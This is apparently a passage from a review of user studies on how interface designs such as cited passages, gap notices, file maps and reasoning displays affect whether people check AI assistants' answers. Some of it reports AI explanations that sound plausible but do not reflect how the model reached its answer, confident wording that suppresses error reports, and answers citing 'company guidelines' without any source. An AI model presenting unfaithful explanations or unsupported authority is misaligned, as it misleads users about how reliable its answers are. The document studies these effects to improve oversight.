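PaperTrail compares an answer with its sources claim by claim, and gives readers more detail than a passage does. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested it with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, who each edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words on Mars missions. The participants used PaperTrail for one text and, for the other, an interface that opened the exact passage when they clicked a citation.

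Participants trusted the language model less after using PaperTrail. Their average rating was 3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22 after the simpler interface (*d* = 0.44, p = .015). To measure reliance, the researchers compared the draft with the edited version:

$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{words added, deleted or replaced}}{\text{words in the longer version}}$$

A score of 1 means the person changed nothing. The averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .313). Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use.

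So people became warier but edited no more than before. They had about 20 minutes for each text and had to learn a new interface, which may have left little time to act on their doubts. The score also measures only how much people changed, not whether the changes were right, so someone who corrects the one false figure in a draft scores almost the same as someone who overlooks it. The experiment therefore can't show whether PaperTrail helped people find errors. It also isn't evidence against source traces, since both interfaces had them.

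### Making gaps visible

A system can also tell readers what is missing. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked 21 crowd workers which of two answers to the same question they trusted more. One answer drew on relevant passages, and the other on weaker passages or only on what the model had learned in training. The workers then judged the same pair again with the supporting passages or with notices saying, for example, that an answer had "no traceable origin" or left out part of the topic.

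Workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before they saw this information and in 165 afterwards. The notices practically identified the worse answer, so the increase mainly shows that many people act on a plain, accurate warning. In the other 135 comparisons, workers still didn't choose the better answer, sometimes because the worse one was clearer or gave more practical advice. Six workers supplied 180 of the 300 judgements, and being asked the same question twice may have encouraged people to change their minds.

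Such notices also depend on what the software can detect. It can easily report that the search returned no passages, but it can't report that the search missed the 2026 policy unless something, such as a revision link, connects that policy to the earlier version.

*VizCopilot* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead lets people see which files a chatbot did not retrieve. The prototype adds a map of the company's files to an enterprise chatbot modelled on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each file is a dot, related files sit together, and the map highlights the ones the chatbot retrieved. An employee who asked about the tender might notice that the dot for the 2026 policy was not highlighted.

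Fourteen people who had used Microsoft 365 Copilot tried the prototype on about 10,000 emails, files and other items from a fictitious company. When they asked who a certain employee was, the chatbot merged several people with the same name into one. Ten of the fourteen noticed this by looking at the files. However, everyone had used a version without the map first, so practice may have helped, and Lee and colleagues don't report how many people noticed the error without the map. Participants also checked less when a question felt simple, though it often wasn't.

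### Showing people the model's reasoning

Fewer studies have shown people the text a model writes before its answer. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited 125 high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could follow the subject but not solve the problems. Each of them judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and saw one of five displays:

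| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so at face value it helped. This result doesn't support their conclusion that reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The one-sided argument fits that conclusion better, because it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

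None of these differences is reliable. Each group had 25 people who judged four wrong answers each, so every percentage in the last column is based on about 100 judgements, and the difference between two percentages has a standard error of about 7 points. Chance could easily produce the fall from 54% to 47% with arguments for and against, although giving both is a promising idea to test again.

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what the displays contained. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% for the reasoning text. But a different model had written the arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had finished, so they could not have been a record of how it reached the answer. The arguments were plausible but not faithful, and a company that asks its staff which explanations they like best will probably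 get plausible ones.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers notice flaws in an AI system's reasoning. Each of 800 people saw a picture with a short story, the system's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its reasoning. In some versions, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail.

When asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error, 69% of readers said yes if it had a contradiction, 66% if it had an invented detail, and only 39% if it was missing a step. Even these figures overstate how well readers detected errors, since 15.5% also reported an error in sound reasoning. A confident tone, with phrases like "without doubt", reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone, but made no detectable difference to how much people said they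 trusted the system.

Moral judgements about pictures differ greatly from purchasing decisions, but people's difficulty in noticing omissions matters in purchasing too. Reasoning that compares €40,000 with the old limit leaves out the newer policy but contains no contradiction or invented fact. Employees may notice even fewer omissions than the people in this study did, because nobody at work asks them whether the reasoning contains an error.

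It is also unclear how many employees would read the reasoning. In a survey for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine people said they sometimes or often reviewed such reasoning, but the researchers had recruited them for their experience with reasoning models.

### What people question in everyday use

Outside experiments, people decide for themselves what to check. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 real exchanges with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok. In about three quarters, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model classified 28.7% of these replies as asking for evidence or confirmation, or disputing the answer.

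This scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. Among longer conversations, 14.0% of those about technical help were in the tenth with the most scrutiny, compared with 5.2% of those about writing. People may question technical answers more because they see the mistake immediately when a command doesn't work. They would get no such signal if an answer gave an outdated spending limit.

Most answers gave readers little to inspect. The software found phrases that appealed to research, reports or experts in 31.9% of the answers, but a web address in only 1.33%. A small manual check suggests that about a third of those phrases were false matches, and the records may have lost sources that the chatbot displayed separately. The gap is too wide for these errors to explain all of it. An answer that mentions "company guidelines" can sound well sourced without giving the employee a source to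 open.

The effect of reasoning text was again unclear. People who saw it leaned towards disputing the answer in one of the two collections, and towards asking for evidence in the other. The records also don't show what people did outside the chat. If someone opened a source, found it sound and moved on, the analysis counts this as accepting the answer without a visible check.

Making people more suspicious of an AI system may do little to make them check its answers. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, mostly students, and found almost no correlation between general trust in a chatbot's answers and double-checking them (r = .01). The 95% confidence interval runs from −.15 to .17, so any link is probably weak. After Pyae removed five people who had given the same response to every question, the correlation was −.12, so people with more trust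 may check slightly less.

The earlier survey of 319 knowledge workers found that people thought less critically when they were more confident in the AI. The two results are compatible, because that survey asked about confidence in the AI for one task, while Pyae asked about chatbots in general. Someone may have a low opinion of chatbots and still accept an answer without checking it when the task looks easy.

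Reported checking also depended on the kind of content, with 68% of people saying they always verify facts, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas. Two thirds said they double-check information before acting on it, but in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people opened a link for only about a quarter of the answers that had one. This may be partly because little was at stake in that experiment, but people probably also overestimate how often they check.

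### From one session to months of work

None of these studies followed professionals using an assistant over several months, during which they could become better or worse at judging its answers. Theta was wrong half the time, whereas an employee whose assistant is wrong once in twenty answers may soon stop opening the sources. But she may also learn that the assistant is good at finding contacts and bad at anything with a date. Participants in the Theta experiment could not learn this way, because nobody told them which answers were wrong.

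The studies with more realistic users have other gaps. The NASA researchers worked with unfamiliar papers, for a text they would never have to defend. The people who tried the map knew nobody at the fictitious company, whereas an employee might know at once that two colleagues share a name. The chat records come from real use but don't include whether the accepted answers were right or what happened to anyone who acted on them. Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of assistants that organisations provide in real settings.

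### Designing the interface for checking

The best-supported change is to show the exact passage next to the claim instead of a link to a document. In the study by Irons and colleagues, showing the passage rather than the whole article saved about 13 seconds per judgement, without a detectable loss of accuracy. Readers should still be able to open the passage in its place in the document, since they may need more context to check a summary.

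Good evidence also weighs against adding a persuasive explanation to every answer by default. In all three experiments that tested such explanations, people accepted more answers, and in the two larger ones they became worse at catching errors. An assistant could give the answer and the passage first, and explain only when the employee asks. Arguments for and against an answer may work better than a one-sided explanation, but this is a conjecture that a larger study would need to confirm.

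Interfaces should make conflicts and gaps visible. The results on contradictory explanations and on notices about missing sources both suggest that people respond to specific signs of a problem. For the tender, the assistant could display "€50,000 (2024 policy)" and "€30,000 (2026 policy)" side by side. No study here tested a notice that a newer document has replaced the cited one, so its benefit is a reasonable conjecture. Software should also avoid phrases such as "according to company guidelines" when it has no passage to show.

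General warnings help much less. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better in a separate study covering three kinds of task. A notice such as "This assistant often misses policy changes from the past year" would therefore probably help more than a disclaimer under every answer.

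More checking also makes sense where an error would do more harm, since people can't examine everything and tend to skip questions that feel simple. The assistant could let an employee look up the canteen's opening hours without interruption, but require her manager to open the passage before approving an extension above €10,000. Biswas and Lin cite earlier research in which making people think before they accepted AI advice reduced overreliance but took more effort. It is unknown whether managers would still read the passage after a hundred such approvals.

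A company can test this on its own staff. It could prepare 50 purchasing questions and give ten of them wrong answers of the kind its assistant produces. It could then count how many wrong answers people catch with each display, and how many right answers they reject. It should tell staff about the tests beforehand and keep the wrong answers out of real decisions. Repeating the test with new questions after three months will also show whether people have stopped checking.
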